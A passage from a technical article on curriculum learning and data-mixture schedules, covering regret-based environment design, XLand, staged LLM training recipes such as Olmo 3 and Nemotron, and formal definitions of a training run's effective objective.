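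*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis et al., 2021) extended the guarantee to a version of prioritised replay that trains only on replayed levels and uses new random levels only for scoring. If the agent also trains on the random levels, its worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to $2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of replay and $B^+ - B^-$ is the range of possible scores. With scores between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.2 when $p = 0.9$, but it rises to 1 when $p = 0.5$ and so guarantees nothing.

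### What the estimates measure

Prioritised replay has no second agent, so it estimates regret using a network that predicts the agent's future score. One estimate, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which results exceed the predictions. Another, maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the predicted score from the best score so far on that level.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both regret estimates on 2,500 robot-navigation levels. The second estimate rose slightly with the agent's success rate and was unrelated to whether the agent had anything left to learn. The first was a little better, but so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had already solved. Choosing levels by true regret worked well where they could compute it. The theorem may therefore describe an objective that practical replay methods do not optimise.

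Their alternative scores each level by p(1 − p), where p is now the agent's success rate. This is highest at 50% and zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. It beat the regret-based methods and random sampling in four domains. Their program trains on a mixture of the highest-scoring levels and random ones. An idealised version that sampled every level in proportion to p(1 − p), and took plain gradient steps on its success rate, would climb

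$$\sum_i \left(\frac{p_i^2}{2} - \frac{p_i^3}{3}\right)$$

This is also a single objective, but it differs from worst-case regret. Raising a level's success rate from 45% to 55% increases this objective about five times as much as raising it from 0% to 10%.

### XLand

DeepMind's 2021 XLand agents trained on tasks that combined a 3D world, a set of other players and a goal for each player. Goals were logical combinations of simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. An agent earned one point for each time step, out of 900, in which its goal was satisfied.

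The program proposed random tasks and tested each with ten attempts by the agent and ten by a control that acted at random. It accepted a task if

- the agent rarely scored high,
- the agent usually beat the control by a set margin, and
- the control did not do well.

These tests removed tasks that were too easy, too hard or solvable by luck. For example, one possible setting rejected any task on which the agent had scored more than 450 points in any attempt.

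The thresholds also changed during training. The program trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds, and periodically compared them. When one agent was better than another, the program replaced the worse agent's parameters and thresholds with the better agent's, then slightly altered the copied thresholds.

The comparison used normalised percentiles because raw averages give more weight to tasks with large scores. Suppose the best known scores on two tasks are 500 and 10. One agent scores 450 and 0, and another scores 400 and 10. The first has the higher average, 225 against 205, although it fails the second task. Dividing by the best known scores gives 0.9 and 0 for the first agent, and 0.8 and 1 for the second. When each agent's normalised scores are sorted from worst to best, the second agent's are higher at both positions, so it counts as better.

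The second agent dominates on percentiles but not on tasks, because it is still worse at the first task. A weighted sum of percentiles would also not be a fixed weighted sum of tasks, because the task at a given percentile can change as the agent learns.

In practice, the program compared agents using fewer numbers than the 51 in the full measure. The first two of five generations used the share of tasks on which an agent scored at all. Later generations used the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. The best known scores also changed as each generation added new agents, so the scale for judging progress was not fixed.

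*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* reports that replacing the task filter with uniform sampling lowered the normalised score at the 10th percentile by about 65%. This is strong evidence against uniform sampling in a space where many tasks initially give no useful signal, but the researchers did not test a better fixed mixture.

### When the curriculum changes the best policy

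If the hidden variant is A 70% of the time in real use and B 30%, an agent that has to guess should always guess A, and will be right 70% of the time. It then fails on every B level, so a curriculum might raise B's share of training to 60%. The best guess in training is now B, and an agent that learns to guess B will be right only 30% of the time in real use. An agent that minimized worst-case regret by guessing A and B equally often would be right half the time.

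If the agent can see the variant and can learn both answers, the best policy under any mixture that includes both variants is to answer A on A levels and B on B levels. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) state more generally, in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, that changing the distribution of levels does not alter the best policy if the agent's observations identify the level and training includes every level that occurs in real use. The best policy can depend on the distribution when the agent remains uncertain about something relevant.

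They tested this with a game in which the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3 when correct, while the banana gives 10 when correct. Always choosing the banana is therefore best, with an expected reward of 3.0 compared with 2.1 for the apple. If the curriculum raised the apple's share above 77%, the apple would become the best choice. In the experiment, prioritised replay made the shares vary widely, and it did worse than random sampling.

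One correction is to let the curriculum choose the number of rooms but always draw the correct fruit with its real probability. This gave the best results in the fruit game. But showing the agent rare hidden conditions more often can matter for safety, and this correction prevents the curriculum from doing that.

Loss weights could correct the guessing example too. Multiplying the loss by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 on A levels and by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 on B levels restores the 70/30 objective. Loss weights would also cancel the extra emphasis on rare conditions.

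Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, keeps that emphasis but corrects what the agent learns about the odds. At each step, the program copies the current situation into a second simulator and redraws the hidden facts at their real odds, given what the agent has observed. The agent then trains on the reward and next state from the copy. In the guessing example, B could still make up 60% of the levels, but guessing A would earn 0.7 on average.

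The curriculum still determines how often the agent meets each situation. These frequencies don't change the optimum if the agent can choose the best action in each situation independently. A network with too little capacity to do that would have to do worse in some situations to do better in others, and the frequencies would then affect which policy is optimal.

The main test was a racing game with invisible ice. Under the real odds, ice covered about 6% of the track on average in training. If half of the first ten sections had ice, SAMPLR would redraw each later section with a 23% chance of ice. The table gives average scores over ten runs on unfamiliar tracks.

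| Ice on the test track | Random sampling | Prioritised replay | Replay with ice at real odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real odds | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR did better on icy tracks without doing worse under the real odds of ice. Uncorrected replay did worst because it showed the agent less ice than random sampling did, not because it made the agent too cautious about ice. It probably showed less ice because clear tracks allow higher scores and therefore larger regret. SAMPLR needs the real odds and a simulator that can be reset to any state. The experiment supplied both exactly, so it does not show how well the method works with estimated odds.

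### Regret curricula against random sampling

In Rutherford and colleagues' navigation task with several robots, the leading regret-based methods failed to beat random sampling. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, October 2026) reports a broader comparison of 14 curricula for training five simulated four-legged robots to walk over rough terrain. Each pairing of robot and curriculum was run with five seeds, for 350 runs in total.

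The table gives success rates for two of the robots on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on structured terrain, such as stairs. The structured terrain was not used in training. The first three rows are fixed distributions. ACCEL starts from easy levels and edits those with high estimated regret. The terrain curriculum makes the ground harder when at least half of the attempts succeed.

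| | Go1, random | Go1, structured | Barkour, random | Barkour, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full difficulty | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Easy | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Mixed difficulty | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| Prioritised replay | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |

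Prioritised replay drew its new levels from the full-difficulty distribution and beat plain sampling from it. On the random terrain, sampling easy levels at random did much better than either. Much of a curriculum's apparent advantage on that terrain can therefore come from easier training levels, which a fixed distribution can also provide. The test levels are easy too, which favours methods that train on easy levels.

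On the structured terrain, the terrain curriculum beat all three fixed distributions on both robots. On random terrain at full difficulty, it gave Go1 a success rate of 19.1%, significantly higher than any of the fixed distributions, including one that trained on exactly this kind of terrain. Training directly on a distribution was therefore not the best way to succeed on it within a limited number of steps.

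Gilewicz and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulated steps, not counting those taken by PAIRED's second agent. They did not correct their significance tests for the many comparisons. No method was among the best on every robot and test. A finer search over fixed difficulties might have closed some of the gap.

### Training on a task for what it leads to

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, study curricula whose goal is explicitly a fixed weighted sum. For a run with N curriculum decisions, the goal is to maximise the expected value of

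$$\sum_m w(m)\,P(m;\pi_N)$$

where w(m) is the importance of task m and P is the final agent's performance on it. The best sampling probabilities need not resemble these weights, because practice on one task can help with another.

A common rule favours tasks on which performance has recently changed most. Pappalardo and colleagues show that choosing the task with the largest expected immediate improvement is optimal if all tasks matter equally and training on one neither immediately affects the others nor changes how much the agent can learn later. These conditions rarely hold when one network learns every task. Researchers also disagree on how to use recent progress. The scheduler in *T3S* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead gives more training to tasks that are improving slowly.

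Pappalardo and colleagues' October 2026 experiment used 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game. Before training, a language model predicted from descriptions of the goals which ones would help with others. The curriculum multiplied recent progress on each goal by a value that combined the goal's own importance with its predicted benefit to other goals. It also gave some training to goals whose prerequisites the agent seemed to have mastered.

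In one set of runs, a single target had all the weight. The table gives average success over five seeds after about 1.5 billion steps.

| Target | Target only | Recent progress | With language-model judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 0% | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 wood | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 0% | 79% |

The target-only runs trained on exactly the developer's objective and still failed. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the goal, so without any successes it had almost nothing to learn from.

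When all 256 goals had equal weight, both progress-based curricula beat uniform sampling, even though uniform sampling trains directly on the equally weighted average. The language model's judgments made little difference to the final result for an ordinary agent, but they raised average success from 25.5% to 31.3% for an agent that could reuse behaviour learned for other goals.

The experiment did not include a fixed mixture that favoured the prerequisites. In the best run on the wood target, the curriculum concentrated first on smaller amounts of wood and later on 64. A run with a fixed mixture of the same goals, in the same total proportions, would show whether that order was necessary.

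## What published training recipes show

In most of the recipes below, a language model's developers chose the training tasks, rather than a program as in the game curricula. They divided training into stages and gave each stage its own fixed mixture of tasks. Each stage therefore trains on a fixed weighted sum of the task objectives, and the whole recipe is close to a pre-set schedule.

### Fixed and changing mixtures

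Chen and colleagues report that fixed mixtures dominated early research and applications because they are simple to implement. Their survey classifies methods and does not count released models, but it lists the sampling temperatures of eight multilingual models. Seven kept one temperature throughout. The eighth, mmBERT, raised it from 1.43 to 2 and then to 3.33. With the French and Romanian data, those temperatures would give Romanian 5%, 11% and 22% of the examples. The Cooldown schedule described earlier instead lowers the temperature from 5 to 1.

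The survey also compares how much extra compute the methods need. Setting the mixture by a rule, such as a temperature, needs almost none. Searching for a mixture with small models takes extra training, and the developer may have to repeat the search after changing the model, the settings or the datasets. Adaptive methods that reuse losses or gradients from the main run are among those that need the least, although a little extra compute per step adds up over a long run. Methods that train a separate controller to choose the mixture need more, and a controller trained on a small model may work badly on a large one.

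Released models are commonly trained in stages. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares them by their general, annealing and long-context phases, where annealing means lowering the learning rate while training on selected data. These phases change the learning rate and context length as well as the data mixture.

### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI published the recipe for its 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, along with its data, code and intermediate models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages before fine-tuning. The table shows these stages for the larger model. The shares in the last column assume that the mid-training data reused there kept their proportions.

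| | Pretraining | Mid-training | Long-context extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5.5 trillion | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Learning rate, peak to end (× 10⁻⁴) | 6.0 to 0.62 | 2.07 to 0 | 2.07 to 0 |
| Tokens per sequence | 8,192 | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| Web pages and encyclopedias | 76% | 27% | 18% |
| Scientific and other PDFs | 14% | 5% | 37% |
| Code | 7% | 20% | 13% |
| Mathematics | 3% | 19% | 13% |
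| Questions, instructions and worked reasoning | 0% | 28% | 19% |

The team ran mid-training twice with different random seeds and averaged the two models' parameters. On a group of mathematics tests, the model scored 48.4 after pretraining, 66.8 and 65.4 after the two mid-training runs, and 69.7 after averaging. The long-context stage then lowered the score to 61.4.

Mid-training barely changed the overall data mixture. Mathematics made up 3.4% of the tokens in pretraining alone and 3.7% in pretraining plus one mid-training run. Questions, instructions and worked reasoning made up 0.5% of the combined total. If only totals mattered, training on a fixed mixture with these shares would have worked as well, which seems unlikely given how much the mathematics score rose. But no such run was reported for comparison, and mid-training changed other things too.

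The kind of mathematics data changed in mid-training. All of it was synthetic, and more than half came from a set that its developers had made to raise scores on GSM8K. About a billion more tokens came from new problems modelled on the training questions of MATH, another benchmark. Both benchmarks count towards the mathematics score. The learning rate also more than tripled at the start of mid-training before falling to zero, and the batch size halved. The jump in the score therefore combines the effects of better-matched data, a new learning-rate schedule and timing.

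### How the team chose the mixtures

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used to choose the pretraining mixture. Like RegMix, it uses small models to predict the best mixture. For Olmo 3, these models had 30 million parameters and were each trained on 3 billion tokens. For every test task, the team fitted a formula that predicts the loss on correct answers from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss, averaged over all tasks with equal weight.

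Models with one million parameters, the size used in RegMix, ranked mixtures with a correlation of 0.73 to the ranking from billion-parameter models. For small models with 15 million parameters or more, the correlation was above 0.89.

The search also limited repetition to about four to seven passes through any dataset. The final mixture uses the mathematical web pages about 4.5 times and the code three times, but only 4.5 trillion of the 8.1 trillion tokens in the web pool. The limited supply of data therefore helped set the weights, since some mixtures would have needed more than existed.

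The order in which datasets became ready also affected the weights. The team first chose the shares of different web topics, then those of programming languages, and later added the PDFs, which took longer to prepare. Each time, they kept the earlier proportions fixed relative to one another. In a test with five rounds of changes to the datasets, this shortcut achieved 95% of the improvement from recomputing everything and needed 74% fewer small models. A developer's published weights may therefore reflect the project's timetable, although in this test the shortcut lost little of the improvement.

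For mid-training, the team tested individual datasets in short runs, usually with 5 billion tokens of the new data and 5 billion of web text, and compared the results with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text. This comparison isolates a dataset's value late in training, but it does not show whether the same data would have been more useful earlier.

They also trained full mid-training runs on two lopsided mixtures, which give a rough view of the trade-offs within the stage.

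| Mid-training mixture | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice, non-science | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly web, questions and instructions | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Mostly mathematics, code and reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

The final mixture scores 3.5 points lower than the second row on mathematics and 7.8 points higher on non-science questions. A straight line between the two lopsided results would predict only about 70.5 on those questions at the final mixture's mathematics score. Within this stage, then, the developers got a good compromise from an ordinary fixed mixture and did not need to change the weights partway through.

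### Reasons for using stages

Ettinger and colleagues give several reasons for training in stages, and only one depends on the model learning better from data in a certain order. For that one, they argue that small datasets may have too little effect in pretraining and are better kept for mid-training. A dataset of 0.9 billion tokens is 0.9% of mid-training but less than 0.02% of pretraining. But if the model goes through it once, it supplies the same number of tokens in either stage, so keeping it for later helps only if timing matters, as it did in the controlled tests described earlier.

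Their other reasons are practical. Question-and-answer data affect test scores so much that including them in pretraining could hide differences between other datasets. Training on long sequences is also slower. The 7-billion-parameter model processed 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU in pretraining and 4,000 in the long-context stage. Even if long documents were equally useful throughout training, a developer might save them for the end to reduce computing costs.

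Training in stages also makes experiments faster. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 45 days, and mid-training took about a day and a half, including averaging and evaluation. While pretraining was still running, the team could test candidate mid-training mixtures on earlier models. To test a different mixture from the start of training, they would have had to repeat most of the 45 days.

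Other developers change the mixture by different amounts. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model trained on 20 trillion tokens chosen for diversity, then 5 trillion chosen for quality and benchmark accuracy. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), mid-training has three stages totaling about 600 billion tokens, with sequences of up to 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. The share of knowledge data rises from 10.5% to 14.2% across the stages, and the share of data on tool use and long tasks rises from 1.5% to 3.3%. The other main categories change little, so a fixed mixture could approximate this schedule, except for the sequence lengths.

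Developers also order the training stages differently. Ettinger and colleagues note that developers extended the context of Llama 3.1 before mid-training, of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 after it, and of GLM-4.5 after supervised fine-tuning. Token budgets for context extension range from under 20 billion to 840 billion. All these models worked well enough to release, so a successful release is weak evidence of which order is best.

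A recipe's popularity is not independent evidence for its schedule, because developers copy one another. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, kept most of Olmo 3's training settings and stages in order to compare the two architectures fairly. A copied recipe may also not work as well for another model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports failing to reproduce the gains from Olmo 3's long-context mixture. It also found essentially no improvement beyond about 30 billion tokens of long-context training, whereas longer training had helped Olmo 3.

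The use of training stages in released models is weak evidence that no fixed mixture would do as well. Developers would use stages even if the order had no effect on the final model, because some data is scarce, some sequences take a lot of compute to train on, and developers need to run experiments without using much compute.

### The training re-evaluation curve

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness propose a way to judge the timing in a recipe without training the model many times. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, they take a finished model and measure its loss on every batch it trained on, in the original order. If $B_t$ is the batch at step t and $\theta_T$ are the final parameters, the training re-evaluation curve is

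$$L_{re}(t) = L(B_t;\theta_T)$$

All the batches come from the same mixture, so on average they are equally hard. If the model had retained them equally well, the curve would be flat. But it has a valley at one part of training, and the finished model does best on the data from that part. Bergsma and colleagues suggest putting the most valuable data there.

The test used models with 610 million parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens, of which 5 billion came from a mixture rich in code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, ten models each received the code-rich data in a different tenth of the run. Under all three schedules, placing that data in the tenth with the lowest re-evaluation loss gave the lowest final loss on new code-rich text. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and the best position for the code-rich data was before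 the drop.

Placing the data in the valley also beat spreading the same data evenly through the run. Unlike the recipes above, this test directly compares a schedule with a fixed mixture at equal exposure. However, it measured the loss on code-rich text, so performance on general text may have been worse.

The position of the valley depends mainly on how long AdamW retains its updates. Besides following gradients, AdamW shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, by a factor set by the weight decay λ. Writing $u_t$ for the normalised gradient $m/\sqrt{v}$, the update is

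$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{u_t}{\lambda}\right)$$

The parameters are thus a running average of past updates over roughly the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. As a fraction of a run of T steps, this timescale is $\tau = 1/(\eta\lambda T)$, where η is the peak learning rate. The running average of gradients discussed earlier is separate and much shorter, and large changes to it barely affected the curve's shape.

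When the learning rate changes, the update from step i has a weight in the final parameters of

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda\prod_{j>i}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

Early updates have a low weight because later shrinking removes most of them, and the last updates have a low weight because the learning rate is small. If the rate falls linearly to zero and warm-up is ignored, the weight peaks when a fraction $\sqrt\tau$ of the run remains. With τ = 0.04, the peak is 80% of the way through the run.

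This average alone does not predict the curve well, because an early update can lose its value as the rest of the model changes. Bergsma and colleagues therefore predict the curve's shape as

$$1 - \sqrt{c(t)}\;t^m$$

where t now runs from 0 to 1 over training and c(t) is the weight rescaled to peak at 1. A larger m discounts early data more. With m = 1, the valley in the example moves from 80% to 84% of the way through. They fitted a rule for m on models with 111 million parameters, and the predicted curves had correlations of about 0.98 with the real ones for models with up to 3.3 billion.

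The method has also been applied to published recipes, including Llama 3's. Llama 3's developers found that training on GSM8K's training questions at the end helped their 8-billion-parameter model but not their 405-billion-parameter one. For the larger model, this phase lasted about three steps at a learning rate already close to zero, so the updates had almost no weight in the final parameters. That explanation fits the result, but a stronger model might also have had less to gain from these questions.

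In the largest test, Bergsma and colleagues started with a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 900 billion tokens, with its learning rate reduced to zero. They raised the rate again and trained the model on another 18 billion tokens, including a 1.3-billion-token block with extra mathematics. Placing the block halfway through gave a lower loss on mathematical web text than placing it at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. But at the highest rate, even the model with the block halfway through ended up worse than before the extra training.

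The differences were small, as expected when the block made up only 0.14% of training. The comparison was between placing the block in the middle and placing it at the end, so it supports the prediction about position but doesn't show that a block works better than an even mixture at this scale. In another run, the mathematics was placed about 97% of the way through the original pretraining, and the result matched the best one from continued training without the extra training.

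### Reinforcement learning in stages

Recipes for reinforcement learning differ more visibly in how they order training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), also from NVIDIA, trains on one domain after another. It begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model of human preferences, then moves to instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. The developers put RLHF first because it makes answers less wordy and repetitive, which leaves more room for reasoning within a token limit such as 64,000.

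*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for training domains separately. Later stages rarely damage earlier skills, each domain can have its own settings, and computers waste less time when all the answers in a stage take about the same time to write and check. The last two reasons would apply even if the order of the stages made no difference to the model.

Their recipe is also not strictly sequential. Before RLHF, it trains several domains together when their answers have similar formats and take similar effort to check. It then adds distillation, where the model learns to imitate the best earlier version of itself in each domain. This is meant to recover skills that declined during training, so forgetting still needed a remedy. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar step after successive stages for reasoning, tool-using tasks and general behaviour.

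NVIDIA instead trained Nemotron 3 Super on all the environments together to prevent such losses. It then trained the model on software engineering alone, because attempts at those tasks are slow, and finished with RLHF. NVIDIA has thus cited preventing forgetting as a reason both to separate domains and to combine them.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares its model with Nemotron 3 Nano, which started from the same pretrained model. The Cascade model scored higher on nearly every test, including 87.2 against 68.3 on a set of programming problems. Yang and colleagues present this as evidence for their combination of staged training and distillation. But the two models also had different fine-tuning data, and the Cascade model's included several million competition-mathematics examples with answers written by other models. To isolate the effect of the stages, the developers would have to train copies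 of one fine-tuned model on the same prompts, one copy in sequence and the others in several fixed mixtures.

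## Competing definitions of the effective objective

A published recipe gives a mixture for each stage of training, but no single objective for the whole run. For the larger Olmo 3 model, mathematics made up 3.7% of the tokens in pretraining and mid-training combined, but 19% in mid-training alone. A reader could take either number as the weight the developers gave to mathematics.

The effective objective of a run is the objective an observer attributes to it afterwards, based on its schedule, path or result. It has at least eight definitions, which disagree even for a model with one parameter. In the earlier example, with $L_1=\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and $L_2=\tfrac12(x+1)^2$, training starts at x = 0 and spends one unit of time on task 1 and then one on task 2. It ends at x = −0.40, where $L_1$ = 0.98 and $L_2$ = 0.18.

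### Weights from the schedule

The simplest definition uses each task's share of the total exposure:

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T w_i(t)\,dt$$

*Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) uses the term "effective data mixture" for this average when describing DoReMi. In the example, the weights are (0.50, 0.50) in either order, but the reverse order ends at +0.40, so exposure does not distinguish the two runs.

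Multiplying exposure by the learning rate η(t) gives

$$\frac{\int_0^T \eta(t)\,w_i(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T \eta(t)\,dt}$$

The numerator is the cumulative learning rate that *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* uses for mathematics. The example has a constant rate, so the weights stay at (0.50, 0.50). If the developer cut the rate to a fifth of its value when task 2 began, the weights would be (0.83, 0.17) and the run would end at x = 0.34, on task 1's side.

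Discounted exposure also allows for later training that overwrites earlier training. Let d(t) be the fraction of a small change to the parameter at time t that survives to the end. The weights are then

$$\frac{\int_0^T \eta\,w_i\,d\;dt}{\sum_j\int_0^T \eta\,w_j\,d\;dt}, \qquad d(t)=\exp\!\left(-\int_t^T \eta(s)\,h(s)\,ds\right)$$

where h(s) is the curvature of the loss in use at time s. In the example the curvature is always 1, so the discount is the $e^{-s}$ found earlier, and the totals of 0.23 and 0.63 rescale to (0.27, 0.73).

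With many parameters, the discount is a matrix. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, consider a run that leaves out one example at step t and otherwise uses the same data in the same order. To first order, a chosen loss L on the final model changes by

$$\eta_t\,\nabla L(\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\right]\nabla\ell(\theta_t)$$

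where ℓ is the loss on the omitted example, $H_k$ is the Hessian at step k and I is the identity matrix. Each later step shrinks the example's effect quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and hardly at all in flat ones. An early text on quantum computing therefore keeps more influence if few later texts cover the same subject. The formula gives a single number only after someone has chosen the loss L, and a different choice can change which data look important.

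Wang and colleagues estimated this influence in a language model with 410 million parameters. It was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. Early gradients can be large, so early data can have more influence than the discount alone would give it. In the one-parameter example, earlier gradients in task 1's phase are larger by exactly the factor by which the extra training that follows them shrinks their effect, so every moment of the phase has equal influence.

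The discount need not be exponential either. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, analyse a regression with many directions of different curvature. Noise that enters u units of time before the end contributes to the final loss in proportion to

$$(u+1)^{-(2-1/\beta)}$$

where β > 1 describes how fast the curvatures fall off. With β = 2, noise from nine units before the end counts about 3% as much as noise at the end. In the one-parameter example, it would count less than a ten-millionth as much. The flat directions account for the difference, since they take so long to forget.

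For AdamW, a developer can calculate a version of the effective objective before training, using the coefficients $c_i$ from *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. With a constant learning rate and a timescale of half the run, two equal phases get weights of 0.27 and 0.73, regardless of the tasks. The coefficients measure how much of each update remains, but not how useful it still is.

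The final-phase definition uses only the last mixture, $w_i(T)$, and gives (0, 1) in the example. It is correct for strongly convex losses if the final phase is long enough to erase the effect of earlier training. In the example, the final phase lasts one unit of time, which is too short for the model to reach x = −1, where training on task 2 alone would take it.

The final task mixture is a less reliable guide to the effective objective when training ends with a low learning rate. *Straight to Zero* (2025) measured finished language models' losses on their training batches, in the original order. Models trained with a constant rate, or one that fell to a tenth of its peak, strongly overfitted to the end of the data. When the rate fell linearly to zero, the loss was lowest on batches slightly before the end.

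### Weights from the finished model

An observer who has only the finished model can look for weights under which it is stationary, so that

$$\sum_i w_i\nabla L_i(\theta_T)=0,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

*Inverse multiobjective optimization* (2019) calls a model with such weights Pareto critical and calls the weights its KKT vector, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions of optimisation theory. In the example, the condition reduces to $x=w_1-w_2$, which gives weights of (0.30, 0.70).

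These weights depend on where training started. If the same schedule starts at x = 3, it ends at 0.01 and the weights are (0.50, 0.50). If it starts at x = 12, it ends at 1.22, and no nonnegative weights work because both losses would fall if x decreased.

A stationary point of a weighted loss also need not be a minimum. In the two-dip example, the adaptive schedule settles at x = 0, where the stationary weights are (0.50, 0.50), but that point is a local maximum of the equally weighted loss. If one model fits every task perfectly, all the gradients are zero, so the model is stationary under every set of weights.

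A different approach is to look for a fixed-weight run that ends with the same losses. It must have the same starting point, length and learning-rate schedule as the original. If $\theta_T^{\,w}$ is the model that training with constant weights w produces, the condition is

$$L_i(\theta_T^{\,w})=L_i(\theta_T)\quad\text{for every task } i$$

In the example, a fixed-weight run of length 2 ends at $(1-e^{-2})(w_1-w_2)$. Setting this equal to −0.40 gives weights of (0.27, 0.73). These differ from the stationary weights because the matching run is still moving towards its minimum at x = −0.46 when it stops.

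The table gives the weights on tasks 1 and 2 for the original run and for the version with the lower learning rate on task 2.

| Definition | Constant rate, ends at −0.40 | Rate cut to a fifth for task 2, ends at 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Exposure times learning rate | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.83, 0.17 |
| Discounted exposure | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.74, 0.26 |
| Final phase | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
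| Stationarity | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Matching fixed-weight run | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.74, 0.26 |

Discounted exposure agrees with the matching run in both columns because the two losses have the same curvature, so the effect of earlier training fades at the same rate whichever task is in use. When the curvatures differ, the two generally disagree.

### Objectives from the rule or the design

If an adaptive rule has a potential function, that function is a natural candidate for the effective objective. It is a function U of the losses with

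$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial L_i}=c\,w_i\quad\text{for every task } i$$

where c is a positive factor that all the tasks share and that affects only the speed of training. U is usually not a weighted sum, so this definition gives a formula instead of a list of weights.

The example run has no such function. It passes x = 0.3 twice, moving right while training on task 1 and left while training on task 2. The losses at x = 0.3 are the same both times, so a rule based only on the current losses would have to move x in the same direction both times.

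Where a potential exists, it can reveal an objective that nobody deliberately chose. Davis and Recht point out that designers of reinforcement-learning algorithms usually justify the weights on answers as a way to reduce noise, although the weights also determine which function of the pass rate p the training maximises. They also show how to work backwards from a chosen function h(p). Suppose the program samples M answers to a prompt, and s of the other M − 1 are right. It should then weight a right answer more than a wrong one by about

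$$h'\!\left(\frac{s}{M-1}\right)$$

For h(p) = p² with five answers per prompt, the difference is s/2. Its average is exactly 2p, the derivative of p². For most other functions, the average only approximates the derivative, and the approximation improves as M grows.

Finally, the effective objective could be the score S that the developers used to choose the schedule:

$$\min_{\text{allowed schedules}} S(\theta_T)$$

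Rukhovich and colleagues use a target loss in this way, separate from the losses on the individual domains. In RegMix-D, Zhao and colleagues chose each new mixture for its predicted loss on general web text alone. By this definition, that text had all the weight, even though 44% of the training data in the second segment of the offline schedule came from the other domains.

Developers can choose the same schedule using different scores, so the schedule alone does not show which score was used. In the one-parameter example, a developer who cared only about task 2 would put it last, and so would a developer who cared equally about both tasks and started from x = 3.

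Different schedules may also reach the same score. In Zhu and colleagues' model, high-quality and low-quality data teach the same function and differ only in that the low-quality labels are noisier. If the batch size grows towards the end of training at one particular rate, every placement of the high-quality data gives the same final loss to leading order. In this model, the schedule's weights on the two kinds of data reflect how clean the data are rather than competing aims.

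### A run that no weights fit

With two parameters, there may be no stationary weights even for simple convex losses. Let

$$L_1=\tfrac12\left[(x-1)^2+4(y-1)^2\right],\qquad L_2=\tfrac12\left[4(x+1)^2+(y+1)^2\right]$$

Task 1 has its minimum at (1, 1) and curves more steeply in y. Task 2 has its minimum at (−1, −1) and curves more steeply in x. Training starts at (0, 0) and again runs for one unit of time on each task, task 1 first.

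Training on task 1 takes the model to (0.63, 0.98). Training on task 2 then divides x's distance from −1 by $e^4$ but y's distance only by e, so the run ends near (−0.97, −0.27). Write w for the weight on task 1. Stationarity requires

$$w(x-1)+4(1-w)(x+1)=0$$

$$4w(y-1)+(1-w)(y+1)=0$$

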